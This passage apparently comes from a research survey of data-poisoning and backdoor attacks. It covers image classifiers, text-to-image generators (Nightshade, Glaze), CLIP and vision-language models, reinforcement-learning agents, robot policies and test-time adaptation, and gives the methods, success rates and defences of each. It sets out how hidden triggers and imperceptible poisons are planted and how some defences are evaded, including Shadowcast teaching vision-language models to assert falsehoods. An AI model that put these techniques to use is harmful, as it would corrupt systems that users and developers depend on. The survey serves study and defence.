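Success rates vary widely around the average depending on the target, and Xu and colleagues traced this variation to how reliably clean networks classify each target. They trained 100 clean networks on CIFAR-10 and recorded how often the networks classified each test picture correctly, checking after every pass through the training data. They then used the gradient alignment attack on the 50 most reliably classified and 50 least reliably classified pictures in each class. For pictures of planes, the attack succeeded 47.28% of the time on the most reliable group and 93.83% on the least reliable.

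Poisoning 1% of the data made it easy to cause errors on pictures of dogs, whether or not networks classified them reliably. With 0.1% poisoned, the attack succeeded in 26.3% of attempts on dogs that networks classified reliably and 66.2% of attempts on those they didn't. Shafahi and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 2018, when their success rate was 70% on planes that the network classified with low confidence and 53% on planes chosen at random.

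Xu and colleagues argue that researchers should report results on the hardest targets, because an average overstates what an attack can do. For a defender, the easy targets matter at least as much, since an attacker may be free to choose among them. But success on some easy targets is less impressive than it seems. The attack succeeded 98.61% of the time on one picture of a car, but clean networks had labelled that picture correctly in under 3% of the checks, so poisoning mostly replaced one wrong label with another.

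On TinyImageNet, Xu and colleagues altered 0.05% of the data, a tenth of one class. The attack's average success rate ranged from 25% to 94% across groups of targets. Reliability no longer predicted which pictures were vulnerable, probably because the network had too few examples of each class to learn them well. Their attacker knew the training data, the network's design and the training procedure. The networks were ResNets and VGGs, designs about ten years old, so these results don't show how well the attack works on newer designs.

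### Weaknesses that need a signal later

With a backdoor, the attacker does not need to know the exact picture in advance, because they can add the chosen signal, called a trigger, to any picture they want the classifier to get wrong.

Most early triggers were visible patches. Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018), in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, used one that people could not see. Natural pictures differ a great deal in some respects, such as overall brightness, and hardly at all in others, such as certain fine patterns of pixels. Let p be a pattern of length 1 that natural pictures contain so little of that p·x stays between −s/2 and s/2, where s is too small a change to notice. Adding sp to a picture raises p·x by s, which always takes it above s/2. A network could therefore follow this rule:

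if p·x < s/2, answer as usual; otherwise, answer t

The rule never applies to a natural picture, so it does not reduce accuracy. Tanay and colleagues first built this kind of weakness directly into the weights of a network that reads house numbers. The network's accuracy stayed at 92.0%, while the typical length of the perturbation needed to fool it fell from 1.5 to 0.067.

They then tested whether a network would learn such a rule from data. They took a picture of an apple, kept only the part lying in the directions that account for the last 0.5% of the variation in CIFAR-10, and added the resulting faint pattern to some of the training pictures. With the pattern on half the pictures, average accuracy on clean pictures was 94.9%, compared with 95.2% for a network trained without it. Unlike that network, the poisoned networks became extremely sensitive to the pattern. This happened even when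 only 0.1% of the training pictures, or 50, carried the pattern, and the effect weakened substantially only at 0.01%.

In the finished attack, people can see neither the signal in the training pictures nor the trigger at test time. But Tanay and colleagues gave every altered picture the attacker's label t, so a person checking the data could see that the label was wrong. They also started the signal at ten times its final strength and reduced it over the first 50 passes through the data. An outsider who only posts pictures online could not do this. The experiment is strong evidence that networks learn signals people cannot see, but much weaker evidence that an outsider could plant one.

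By contrast, the altered training pictures in *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) keep their correct labels and never contain the trigger, but the trigger is a small, colourful patch that is visible on the test picture. The method uses gradient alignment, with many patched pictures from one class in place of a single target. The altered pictures push the weights in the direction that training on patched, mislabelled pictures would, so the network learns to respond to the patch.

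Souri and colleagues also chose to alter the pictures with the largest gradients, which have the most influence on training, and retrained the surrogate several times on the partly poisoned data. Together these changes raised the success rate from 33.95% to 85.27% on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the pictures altered and the network trained from scratch. Two earlier clean-label backdoors succeeded about 4% of the time under similar conditions.

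The 85.27% success rate required perturbations of up to 16/255, which viewers noticed most of the time in some of the tests described earlier. At 8/255, success fell to 37.32%. It also fell when the attacker did not know the network's design, to about 30% when the perturbations were designed on one network and 54% when they were designed on a group of networks of other designs. On ImageNet, the attack succeeded 44% of the time at 16/255 with 0.05% of the pictures altered, which was again about half of one class. Accuracy on clean pictures fell from 69.76% to 67.84%, which a careful developer might notice.

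### Finding the poisons

Checking pictures by eye does not seem to help much. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected data from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisons that had correct labels. The study provides better evidence that people overlook the perturbations than most attack papers do with their sample pictures.

Automatic filters usually look for training pictures with unusual internal representations. Geiping and colleagues found that their poisons were distributed much like clean pictures, so such filters did little better than guessing. Souri and colleagues tested several defences against their backdoor at 16/255:

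| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.27% | 92.16% |
| Mixup | 69.75% | 91.32% |
| Spectral signatures | 37.17% | 89.94% |
| Activation clustering | 15.17% | 72.38% |
| Differentially private training | 13.14% | 70.00% |

Spectral signatures and activation clustering are filters of this kind. Differentially private training adds noise to the gradients to limit how much any one example can affect the network. This counters poisoning, which relies on a few examples having a large effect, but it can also limit what the network learns from rare genuine examples, which it needs. Geiping and colleagues found a similar tradeoff with their own attack, where reducing its success rate below 15% lowered accuracy by over 20 percentage points.

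Other defences compare the training data with a set of pictures that someone has verified as clean. These are fragile if the verification is imperfect. According to Han and colleagues, one such detector performed worse than guessing after a single poison got into its set of 100 clean examples. Their own method also uses verified poisons. It first trains a separate network on another collection so that similar pictures get similar representations. It then gives each training picture x a score:

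score(x) = Σⱼ gⱼ exp(τ s(x, xⱼ)) / Σⱼ exp(τ s(x, xⱼ))

The sum runs over the verified examples xⱼ, where gⱼ is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean picture. The function s measures how similar two representations are, and τ controls how much weight the closest matches get. A picture that mostly resembles known poisons scores close to 1.

On CIFAR-10, Han and colleagues' defence found at least 480 of the 500 poisons in every test of three attacks without triggers, including feature collision and gradient alignment. It discarded less than 2% of the training data, and the attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time. Against four clean-label backdoors, only one other defence reduced the success rate significantly further than theirs, but it discarded so much data that the network's accuracy fell below 50%.

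A handful of verified poisons is enough for a substantial improvement, but the developer first has to find them in the same training set, and professional annotators mostly fail to recognise them. The method therefore suits a developer who already suspects an attack and can examine some pictures forensically.

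## Perturbations that teach image generators the wrong concept

Poisoned training data can make a classifier mislabel pictures, and it can also teach a text-to-image model the wrong meaning of a word, so a user who asks for a dog may get a cat. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) showed in *Nightshade* that pictures with faint changes and truthful captions can cause this error. They proposed the method as a tool for artists whose work companies use for training without permission.

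### How a generator connects words to pictures

Stable Diffusion and many similar generators are latent diffusion models, which Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, describe as an autoencoder combined with a denoiser. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, compresses each training picture x into a shorter list of numbers, z = enc(x). Training mixes random noise n into those numbers, and the denoiser has to predict the noise from the mixture and the caption c:

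zₜ = √aₜ z + √(1 − aₜ) n

minimise the average of ‖n − nθ(zₜ, t, c)‖² over θ

Here t sets how much noise is added, with aₜ close to 1 when there is little noise and close to 0 when there is a lot. When noise hides most of the picture, the word "dog" in the caption is a useful clue to what was there, so the denoiser learns to use it. The model makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step, guided by the user's prompt. The second half of the autoencoder then turns the result into pixels.

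A developer may train on hundreds of millions of pictures, but few of them concern any one thing. Shan and colleagues counted the nouns in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of about 600 million pictures. Over 92% of the nouns each appeared with fewer than 0.04% of the pictures, or 240,000. When they also counted captions with related meanings, the share was still below 0.2% for over 92% of the nouns. Someone who wants to change what a model draws for "dog" therefore has to outweigh the clean pictures of dogs, while the millions of pictures of other things hardly matter.

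### How Nightshade works

To make a model draw cats when users ask for dogs, an attacker using Nightshade would:

1. Collect pictures of dogs whose captions are clearly about dogs.
2. Have a generator produce pictures of cats to serve as targets.
3. Perturb each dog picture until the encoder represents it much like one of the cats.
4. Leave the captions as they were and put the pictures where a developer will collect them.

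The third step solves this problem:

minimise D(F(x + δ), F(xₐ)) over δ, subject to LPIPS(x + δ, x) ≤ 0.07

F is the part of the generator that turns a picture into an internal representation, xₐ is the cat picture and D is a distance. LPIPS measures how different two pictures look by comparing their representations in a separate network, with the comparison adjusted to match people's judgements. A limit on LPIPS should match what people notice better than a limit on each pixel, but it doesn't correspond to a fixed change in brightness levels.

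In a latent diffusion model, the denoiser receives the encoder's output, not the pixels. If the encoder encodes a dog picture like a picture of a cat, training on it with the caption "dog" therefore has nearly the same effect as training on a cat picture captioned "dog". The perturbation is an adversarial example against the encoder, whose weights usually stay fixed at this stage, and it poisons the denoiser, which is being trained. Shafahi and colleagues' feature collision attack used the same trick on classifiers.

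Shan and colleagues tested four models, one of which they trained from scratch on a million captioned pictures. The other three (Stable Diffusion 2, its successor SDXL and DeepFloyd) had already been trained on very large collections, and the researchers trained them further on 100,000 clean pictures plus the poisoned ones. The attack succeeded about 70–80% of the time with 50 poisoned pictures and over 84% of the time with 200. Fewer than 100 were enough to control what SDXL drew for a chosen word.

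A cruder attack, pairing ordinary pictures of cats with captions about dogs, needed several times as many poisons. Shan and colleagues attribute this to the variety in ordinary cat pictures, which makes their effects on the weights partly cancel, whereas Nightshade's poisons all push the weights towards one clear idea of a cat. Poisons designed using one of the four models also worked on the others over 70% of the time.

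The damage spread to related words. Poisoning "fantasy art", for instance, also spoiled pictures of dragons. Shan and colleagues measured how far each of about 2,000 concepts lay from the poisoned one in the text encoder's representation, and how often the attack succeeded on it:

| Distance from the poisoned concept | Number of concepts (average) | 100 poisons | 200 poisons | 300 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
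| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

An artist who poisons "dog" also affects people who ask for a puppy, which makes the attack harder to undo by checking only the pictures associated with a single word.

When Shan and colleagues poisoned 250 concepts in SDXL at once, the model got worse at prompts in general. Its score on a standard measure of how well pictures match their prompts fell from 0.33 to 0.24. A much older model from 2017 scored 0.26, and random noise scored 0.20. But the attack used 100 poisoned pictures per concept, or 25,000 in total, alongside 100,000 clean ones. Because a fifth of the data was poisoned, this result is weak evidence about what scattered artists could do to a collection of hundreds of millions of pictures.

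People may also notice the changes. The released Nightshade tool lets artists choose the poison's strength, and its user guide warns that stronger poison generally makes the changes more visible.

### Whether it affects commercial generators

All four models were either open or trained by the researchers themselves. There is no public evidence that Nightshade has damaged a company's generator, and outsiders would struggle to collect it because they rarely know what a company trained on or which pictures it filtered out.

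The low number of poisons needed also depends on the test conditions. If the 100,000 clean pictures resembled LAION-Aesthetic, a typical noun would have appeared in the captions of fewer than 40 of them. A hundred poisons would then outnumber the clean pictures of that concept at this stage of training. A company training from scratch on the full collection could have thousands of clean pictures for every concept, and up to 240,000 for a typical one.

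A company may not use the artist's caption. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* that developers now train generators on detailed captions written by vision-language models, which take in pictures and produce text. If such a model correctly describes the dog in a Nightshade picture, the poison should still work, because the new caption is as accurate as the artist's. If the perturbation also fools the captioning model, the new caption describes a cat. That matches the features the generator's encoder extracts from the picture, so the poison is harmless.

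Wu and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Nightshade, turned automatic captioning into a different attack. They perturbed pictures so that the captioning model described the wrong thing, and the generator then trained on the mismatched pairs. A small number of these pairs changed what the generator produced. The perturbation is an adversarial example for the captioning model, and the wrong caption it causes then poisons the generator's training data. Anyone who compared the picture with its new caption could see the error, but automatic captioning is meant to spare people that work.

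The attack also succeeded over 73% of the time against commercial captioning services from Google and Microsoft, whose weights the researchers could not see. This is the closest evidence about commercial systems, but it shows only that the services miscaption such pictures, not that a commercial generator would learn from the captions. Some defences worked, but Wu and colleagues found that an attacker who knew about them could evade them.

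### Glaze protects a style

Some of the same researchers had already released Glaze, which people often confuse with Nightshade. *Glaze* (2023) addresses the threat of someone downloading an artist's pictures and fine-tuning a ready-made generator on them (training it a little further) to imitate the artist. Glaze perturbs the pictures so that the model encodes them as another style. According to the Glaze website, a realistic charcoal portrait may look unchanged to people while a model encodes it as something like a Jackson Pollock. A generator fine-tuned on such portraits then produces the wrong style when someone asks for the artist by name.

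Glaze has an easier task than Nightshade in one respect, because the imitator's fine-tuning set may consist entirely of protected pictures, as with the noise that makes data unlearnable. Nightshade has to affect a model that learns mostly from other people's pictures. But Glaze can do little for a style that the generator already knows. Its developers give Van Gogh and popular kinds of anime as examples.

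Glaze is a defence for one artist, while Nightshade deliberately corrupts a model that other people will use. MediaNama (2024) quotes Nightshade's developers as saying that they want to raise the cost of training on unlicensed pictures until licensing becomes a viable alternative, rather than to break models.

### Removing the perturbations

Hönig and colleagues tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, but not Nightshade. For each of ten artists, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected pictures and asked online workers to compare the resulting imitations with those of a model fine-tuned on the unprotected originals. Just switching to a standard fine-tuning script removed much of Glaze's effect. A simple cleaning method called noisy upscaling weakened the protection more. It adds random noise to a picture, then runs the picture through a model made to enlarge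 noisy images. The model replaces the noise and much of the protection with plausible detail.

Methods like this could produce imitations as good as those made from unprotected art. The judges were not artists; most artists were reluctant to help with a study that might expose the tools' weaknesses. Hönig and colleagues argue that lay judgements still matter because most potential buyers of imitations are not artists either.

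The Glaze developers confirmed that noisy upscaling had a significant effect on the first version of Glaze and some effect on the second, and they released version 2.1, which resists it better. They also objected that the method removes the artist's detail as well as the perturbation, especially in faces and textured work. They had raised a related objection to an earlier removal method, IMPRESS. *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reported that IMPRESS had little effect for artists whose work the generator had not already learned well.

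Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether imperfect protection is worth having. Glaze's developers compare it to spam filters and antivirus software, which are useful even though attackers sometimes beat them, and expect artists to treat their pictures again after each update. The comparison is only partly apt, because a new version of Glaze can't protect copies that an imitator has already downloaded, whereas a new spam filter still protects the next message.

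The most direct evidence against Nightshade comes from Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*. Because anyone can run the protection tools, they could produce as many protected pictures as they liked and train a network on them. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how it works. The network tries to reproduce only the perturbation, δ̂, and leave out the picture's content. If δ̂ contains enough information, the system flags the picture as protected and subtracts it:

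x_clean = x − δ̂

LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and flagged no clean ones, and Foerster and colleagues report that it also removed the poison effectively. The 2025 analysis suggests that this works because current tools produce perturbations with a regular structure, and it proposes more varied patterns as a remedy. But regularity also helps make the poison strong, at least in Nightshade, whose pictures all push a concept in the same direction. Patterns that are harder to detect might therefore have less effect on what the model learns.

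As with unlearnable pictures, a developer who can detect the perturbation but not remove it has no usable picture, so the artist's work still stays out of training. But a cheap and accurate detector weakens the economic argument, because screening a collection would cost far less than licensing one.

Removing at least some kinds of protection no longer requires a specialised system. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave protected pictures to ordinary image-editing models with prompts such as "Denoise this image". This worked across eight case studies, and people rated the results for Mist well above LightShed's. More capable models removed more of the protection. The researchers tried and failed to design perturbations that would survive their method. Nightshade was not among the eight cases, so its resistance is unknown,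 but nothing about its perturbations suggests it would do much better.

### Models that match pictures with text

CLIP and similar models also learn from captioned pictures, but they do not generate images. They learn to give a picture and its caption similar representations, and can then classify a new picture by finding the closest of several descriptions. They are easy to poison. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, added three examples to a training set of three million, and the model mislabeled a chosen picture 40% of the time. With 15 examples in 15 million, the attack succeeded 20% of the time.

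These poisons were perceptible. Carlini and Terzis paired the target picture with captions about something else, such as basketball, so anyone reading the captions would see that they were wrong. Using several different captions mattered because, with only one, the model could have reduced its loss by changing how it represents that caption instead of the picture. They also planted a backdoor by altering 0.01% of the examples, which worked about half the time, but its trigger was a visible checkerboard patch of 16 by 16 pixels. *CleanCLIP* (2023), which studies defences, describes the same combination of visible patches and replaced captions.

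In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), the attacker could not change the captions, so they replaced 1,000 of the 400 million pictures, or 0.00025%. The model then mislabelled the target picture 60% of the time. The captions were genuine but no longer matched their pictures, which was also a visible change. *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) poisoned the text and succeeded up to 95.83% of the time despite three defences, again with text that anyone could read. All these experiments are good evidence that a few examples can steer a very large model, but not that imperceptible signals can.

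*Shadowcast* (2024) comes much closer. It attacks vision-language models with pictures whose accompanying text matches what a person sees, but which are perturbed so that the model represents them as something else. As in Nightshade, the model learns to connect that other concept with the wrong text. As few as 50 poisoned pictures could make a model misidentify what was in a picture or write persuasive falsehoods about it, such as that junk food is healthy. The poisoned pictures also worked on models of other designs and after image compression. The attack needed no trigger and took effect when users asked ordinary questions about ordinary pictures.

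Filtering such data can remove clean examples even when nobody has attacked it. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter that combines several signs of poisoning in pairs of pictures and text. In tests, the filter sometimes removed examples from collections that contained no poison.

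## Agents and other systems that keep learning from their surroundings

Classifiers and image generators learn from collections that somebody has assembled for them. In reinforcement learning, an agent gathers its own data by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings, s, such as the current screen of a video game, then takes an action a and receives a reward r, such as points. A network called the policy gives the probability π(a | s) of each action. In the simplest version of training, the agent plays for a while and then adjusts its weights for each action it took:

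θ ← θ + η G ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

Here G is the total reward that followed the action, usually with later rewards counting for less. Actions that led to high rewards become more likely.

The observation s appears in the gradient, just as the picture x does when a classifier learns. Anything the agent observes through its camera or on its screen can therefore affect its weights, even if it is irrelevant to the task. An attacker may need access only to something the agent will observe while it is learning, not to a dataset.

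### Small changes to an agent's observations

Foley, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Execute Order 66*, tested whether faint changes to game screens could teach an agent a chosen mistake. They altered only the pixels, whereas earlier targeted attacks on such agents had also altered actions and rewards. They picked a target state that the agent would not meet in training and an action they wanted it to take there. They then perturbed training screens to make that action more likely, using gradient alignment, which Geiping and colleagues had developed for classifiers.

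The first game was Breakout, in which the agent moves a paddle and has only four actions. Agents trained on clean screens chose all four about equally often in the target state, so the choice hardly mattered there. With a budget of 1/255, the attack could induce any of the four without lowering the agents' scores.

Seaquest was a harder test. It has 18 actions, and in the target state clean agents chose to move up and right while firing 71.92% of the time, which suggests that this action mattered. Foley and colleagues perturbed 25% of the training data and averaged each result over ten agents:

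| Action the attacker wanted | Chosen by clean agents | Chosen after attack at 1/255 | Chosen after attack at 8/255 | Game score at 1/255 | Game score at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.10% | 77.36% | 92.51% | 1,126 | 948 |
| Down | 0.05% | 30.09% | 65.55% | 951 | 858 |
| Down and left | 0.04% | 78.64% | 85.34% | 927 | 842 |
| Up and right | 6.14% | 76.33% | 88.00% | 1,979 | 2,139 |

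The results at 1/255 are good evidence that a signal people cannot see can steer what an agent learns. But the attack altered a quarter of the training data, while the best attacks on classifiers altered 1% or less. The phrase "a very small fraction of the training data" in Foley and colleagues' conclusion is therefore inaccurate.

The Seaquest attack was also less well hidden. Clean agents scored 1,696 on average, and agents that learned to go left at 8/255 scored 44% less. Only the agents that learned to go up and right scored higher than clean ones, perhaps because clean agents already did something close to that. A developer who had trained a clean agent for comparison would probably notice the attack in the other three cases. Without that comparison, the developer might mistake a low score for an ordinary disappointing training run.

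In a second experiment, Foley and colleagues planted a backdoor. The trigger was a translucent but visible watermark of vertical lines covering a quarter of the screen, which they compare to a roadside billboard. To plant the backdoor, they made faint perturbations, at 8/255, to 5% of the Breakout training data. When the watermark appeared on 1,024 arbitrary screens, the agents took the chosen action between 97.23% and 99.50% of the time. Their scores without the watermark fell only slightly.

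All these attacks used the agent's own weights, and the attack failed when Foley and colleagues tried it without them. They designed perturbations on one Breakout agent and applied them to all of another agent's training data at 8/255. The second agent never took the action they wanted. They suggest this was because the two agents had started from different random weights and were at different stages of training, and that perturbations designed on many agents at once might work better.

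Reinforcement learning is harder for an attacker to steer this way than classifier training. The usual training methods discard old data once the policy has changed, so the attacker has to keep producing new perturbations that suit the current weights. Someone who could read an agent's weights throughout training and edit its screens as they arrived would have access more like that of a malicious insider than that of an outsider who can only place images in the agent's surroundings.

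### Messages with no bearing on the task

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2023) gave the attacker far less access in *Adversarial Cheap Talk*. The attacker cannot change the real observation and can only append a message to it, a short list of numbers m = f(s) computed from the current state s. The message does not directly affect the rewards or the environment's dynamics. The function f stays fixed during training, and the attacker cannot see the agent's actions or weights. "Cheap talk" is a game theory term for messages that are not binding and do not directly affect payoffs.

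Lu and colleagues first proved that such messages have no effect on an agent that learns with a lookup table, provided that the table starts out with the same entries for every message. The table has a separate entry for each pair of state and message. Suppose that one copy of the agent receives messages from rule f and another from rule g. The proof goes step by step:

1. Before training, the entry for (s, f(s)) in the first copy equals the entry for (s, g(s)) in the second, because the starting entries do not depend on the message.
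2. While these entries are equal, both copies choose actions with the same probabilities. They also face the same chances of each reward and next state, which the message cannot change.
3. Both copies therefore update the matching entries in the same way, and the entries stay equal.

The message only changes which row of the table the agent uses for a state. What it learns in one row never affects another.

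A neural network does not store each state's value in a separate row of a table, so an update for one state can change the estimate for another. Suppose a linear learner estimates the value of state A as w_A + w_m m(A) and the value of state B as w_B + w_m m(B), where m is a one-number message. If its estimate for A is too low by e, a gradient step of size η raises w_A by ηe and w_m by ηe·m(A). When both messages are 0, the estimate for B does not change. When both are 3, the estimate for A rises by 10ηe and the estimate for B rises by 9ηe, which is harmful if B is in fact a bad state. If the messages are 3 and −3, the estimate for B falls by 9ηe instead, which helps if B is bad.

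To find a harmful rule for real networks, Lu and colleagues made small random changes to f, trained agents from scratch under each version, and moved f towards the versions under which the agents did worst. For Cartpole, in which an agent balances a pole on a cart, this took more than eight million training runs, which four graphics processors completed in two hours. The message consisted of two numbers, which the agent received alongside the four that describe the cart and pole.

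Agents that trained with these messages did much worse than agents that received random messages or zeros in Cartpole, two other simple control tasks and a small version of Breakout. In Cartpole, the cause resembled the linear example, since training steps from early in an episode worked against those from late in it. When Lu and colleagues searched for helpful messages instead, the steps reinforced each other and the agents learned faster.

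They also used messages to build a backdoor. In a task called Reacher, an agent learns to move a robot arm to a blue circle. By using one rule for messages in training and another at test time, the attacker could make the finished agent reach for a different point, almost as accurately as an agent trained directly to do so. In this task, when the training messages had been random, even an attacker who could practise on the finished agent had less control over it. This meets the test for an effect on learning, because the attacker's control depended on what the agent had seen in training.

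The attack worked on newly trained agents whose weights the attacker had never seen, something Foley and colleagues could not achieve. Lu and colleagues searched for rules that work across a very large number of agents, and the resulting agents responded to the messages in nearly the same way. However, the attacker must be able to simulate the task and the training procedure millions of times, which is feasible for balancing a pole but would be very expensive for a self-driving car.

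A message can be irrelevant to the task and still be perceptible. The messages here were numbers between about −6.3 and 6.3 that anyone inspecting the observations could read. Lu and colleagues give real examples such as interactive billboards in the background of driving data, tags on items in a recommendation system, and financial orders placed far from the current price. People can see all of these but would have no reason to think that they affect learning, as with the image borders that some classifiers rely on.

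In an experiment closer to a perturbation, Lu and colleagues added their signal to the existing observations instead of appending it. This did far more damage, partly because it could make different states look alike. They did not limit the signal to changes that people would miss. As a first defence, they recommend removing any input that outsiders can control and the task does not need. Automatic filters may struggle to find such inputs because each message depends on the state and so contains information about the task.

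### Changing the rewards or the surroundings

The lookup-table proof applies only while the rewards and the behaviour of the surroundings stay the same. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, studied attackers who change one of these. The attacker has a target policy π† in mind and alters the task until that policy beats every other one:

ρ(π†) ≥ ρ(π) + d, for every other policy π

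Here ρ is the average reward per step and d is a safety margin. The agent then correctly learns a task that the attacker has chosen, so a lookup table offers no protection.

Checking every other policy would be hopeless even in small tasks, since ten states with four actions each allow 1,048,575 of them. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that it is enough to check the policies that differ from the target in a single state, of which there are 30. This also shows how to poison the rewards. Suppose that taking action a in state s, and otherwise following the target policy, would earn ρ′ per step and bring the agent to that state in a fraction μ of steps. Lowering the reward for that action by x lowers the average by μx, so the attacker needs

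x ≥ (ρ′ − ρ(π†) + d) / μ

Such a change always exists, so an attacker who controls the rewards can teach any policy. An attacker who can only change how the surroundings respond to actions cannot always succeed. In this work, "stealthy" means that the total change is small, not that it is hard to see. Even so, the change the attacker needs may be large. For example, suppose the other action earns 0.2 more per step, the margin is 0.1, and the agent would visit the state a tenth of the time. The attacker then has to cut the reward by 3.

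An agent that knew about a fixed change of this kind could try to reverse it. In *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Lu, Lai and Xu (2025) prevent this by choosing the false surroundings at random. In their example, one side sends drones to find out whether the other has a strong air defence, and the defender flips a coin to decide whether to show one. The drones' operators then learn nothing about the real defence, even if they know about the coin.

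The agent's expected loss is provably at least gP, where g is the smallest loss from using the wrong policy and P is the probability that the best possible guess about the true surroundings is wrong. With two equally likely possibilities and a fair coin, P is one half. An attacker who tampers only with observations can get a similar effect by picking a random rearrangement of the states and showing the agent the wrong state at every step. That is a drastic change to what the agent sees. The theorem is about withholding information, and we can learn little from it about faint signals.

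### Robots that learn from demonstrations

Many recent robots learn by imitation. A vision-language-action model takes camera images, a written instruction and often the positions of the robot's joints, and produces movements. Developers train it to assign higher probability to the movements in recorded demonstrations. This is closer to training a classifier than to reinforcement learning, and poisoning works much as it does on classifiers.

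In *State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the trigger was a slightly unusual starting pose of a robot arm. Guo and colleagues poisoned 10% of the demonstrations for five real tasks, such as opening a drawer and pressing a button, and trained five different models. When the arm started in the trigger pose, the models failed 89.5% to 98.3% of the time. From an ordinary pose, their success rates were at most 3.7 percentage points lower than those of clean models. Two earlier attacks that used visible objects as triggers were much less reliable on the real arm, probably because lighting and camera angles change how an object looks.

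Three defences adapted from other kinds of model hardly helped. Two of them process the model's input images, which don't contain the trigger. Guo and colleagues also propose a benign use for the method, in which a dataset's owner plants a harmless trigger and later checks whether someone else's robot responds to it.

The results are weaker in simulation. On the longest simulated tasks, two of the five models failed less often with the trigger (45.7% and 43.2%) than without it (51.7% and 53.9%), so there is no sign that the trigger made them fail. Making a robot fail is also an easy goal, since one of the clean models already failed about a fifth of the real-world tasks.

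The starting pose may be easy to overlook, although Guo and colleagues support this with photographs rather than a test of observers. The poisoned demonstrations are easier to spot because the attacker also replaced the recorded movements with wrong ones, which is equivalent to giving a classifier wrong labels. Anyone who replayed the demonstrations would see the arm fail at its task.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, pursued the more demanding goal of making the robot carry out a whole sequence of movements chosen by the attacker. They poisoned 4% of the demonstrations, using a visible object and a special phrase together as the trigger. The robot completed the sequence 58.4% of the time on average across three models in simulation, and 50% of the time with one model on a physical arm.

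Li, Zhao and colleagues also compared attacks on training with attacks on trained models. Adversarial perturbations made with a standard method succeeded in 2.45% to 20.10% of attempts, depending on the model. Stronger test-time attacks using visible patches worked every time on one model but much less often on the others, while backdoors meant only to disrupt the task succeeded over 90% of the time in most cases. The researchers argue that backdoors are better suited to precise control because training can teach the robot something it could not do before. A test-time attack can only trigger behaviour that the weights already make possible.

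These experiments show that robot policies readily learn planted associations, but none combined a faint trigger with demonstrations that still looked right. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, lists backdoors as a threat to a robot's perception, planning and actions. It treats corrupted memory as a separate threat, which fits the distinction between changing a system's weights and changing its stored notes.

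### Classifiers that update after release

A classifier trained on clear photographs does badly in snow or fog, and test-time adaptation tries to correct this using the unlabelled pictures that users submit. It has two main parts:

- **New averages.** Many networks rescale their internal values by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, (z − μ)/σ. The adapting network recalculates μ and σ from the current batch of pictures.
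- **New weights.** The network takes gradient steps that make its own answers more confident, usually by lowering their entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each label.

The pictures have no labels for a person to check them against. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, were the first to attack this process. They placed malicious pictures in a batch of 200 to try to make the network give a chosen wrong label to someone else's unaltered picture. On a version of ImageNet with added noise, blur and weather effects, ten malicious pictures that the attacker could change without limit succeeded at least 92.8% of the time against each of the six adaptation methods tested. When changes were limited to 8/255, the attack needed 32 pictures, or 16% of the batch, to succeed nearly every time.

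Most of the effect came from the averages used to rescale the classifier's internal values, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that faint signals can retrain a classifier in use. If ten of 200 pictures raise an internal value by 10 units each, its mean rises by 0.5, which shifts the rescaled value for every other picture in the batch. Wu and colleagues designed most of their attacks as if the weights would not change, and the attacks worked best on a method that updates only the averages. Averages recalculated for each batch don't affect the next one. If we classify attacks by what it takes to undo their effects, this part of the attack belongs with test-time attacks, even though the misclassified picture is unaltered.

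The attacker in these tests also knew the current weights and could see everyone else's pictures. Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* that such assumptions exaggerate the danger. In their tests, the attacker knows only the classifier's weights at release, sees only the answers to its own pictures, and has to submit those pictures while other people are using the system. They used CIFAR-10 pictures with severe added noise, blur and weather effects. Without adaptation, the error rate on other people's pictures was 43.81%.

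| Attack | TENT | CoTTA | ROID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.72% | 16.46% | 16.37% |
| Error-minimising noise | 32.61% | 17.27% | 17.80% |
| Error-maximising noise | 19.60% | 18.34% | 19.12% |
| Attack of Wu and colleagues, modified | 26.04% | 17.72% | 17.77% |
| New attack with uncertain pictures | 73.86% | 17.54% | 17.00% |

TENT is a simple method that lowers the entropy of the network's predictions, while CoTTA and ROID add safeguards. The second and third rows use the two kinds of noise that make images unlearnable. This noise was much less effective here than when a network trains from scratch only on images containing it.

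The new attack perturbs a picture until the network spreads its probability evenly over the wrong labels. TENT takes large steps in response to such uncertain answers, and its error rose far above what it would have been without adaptation. The attacker tracks the changing weights by training a surrogate model on the classifier's answers to the attacker's own pictures. An attacker who knew the real weights got almost the same result, 73.62%.

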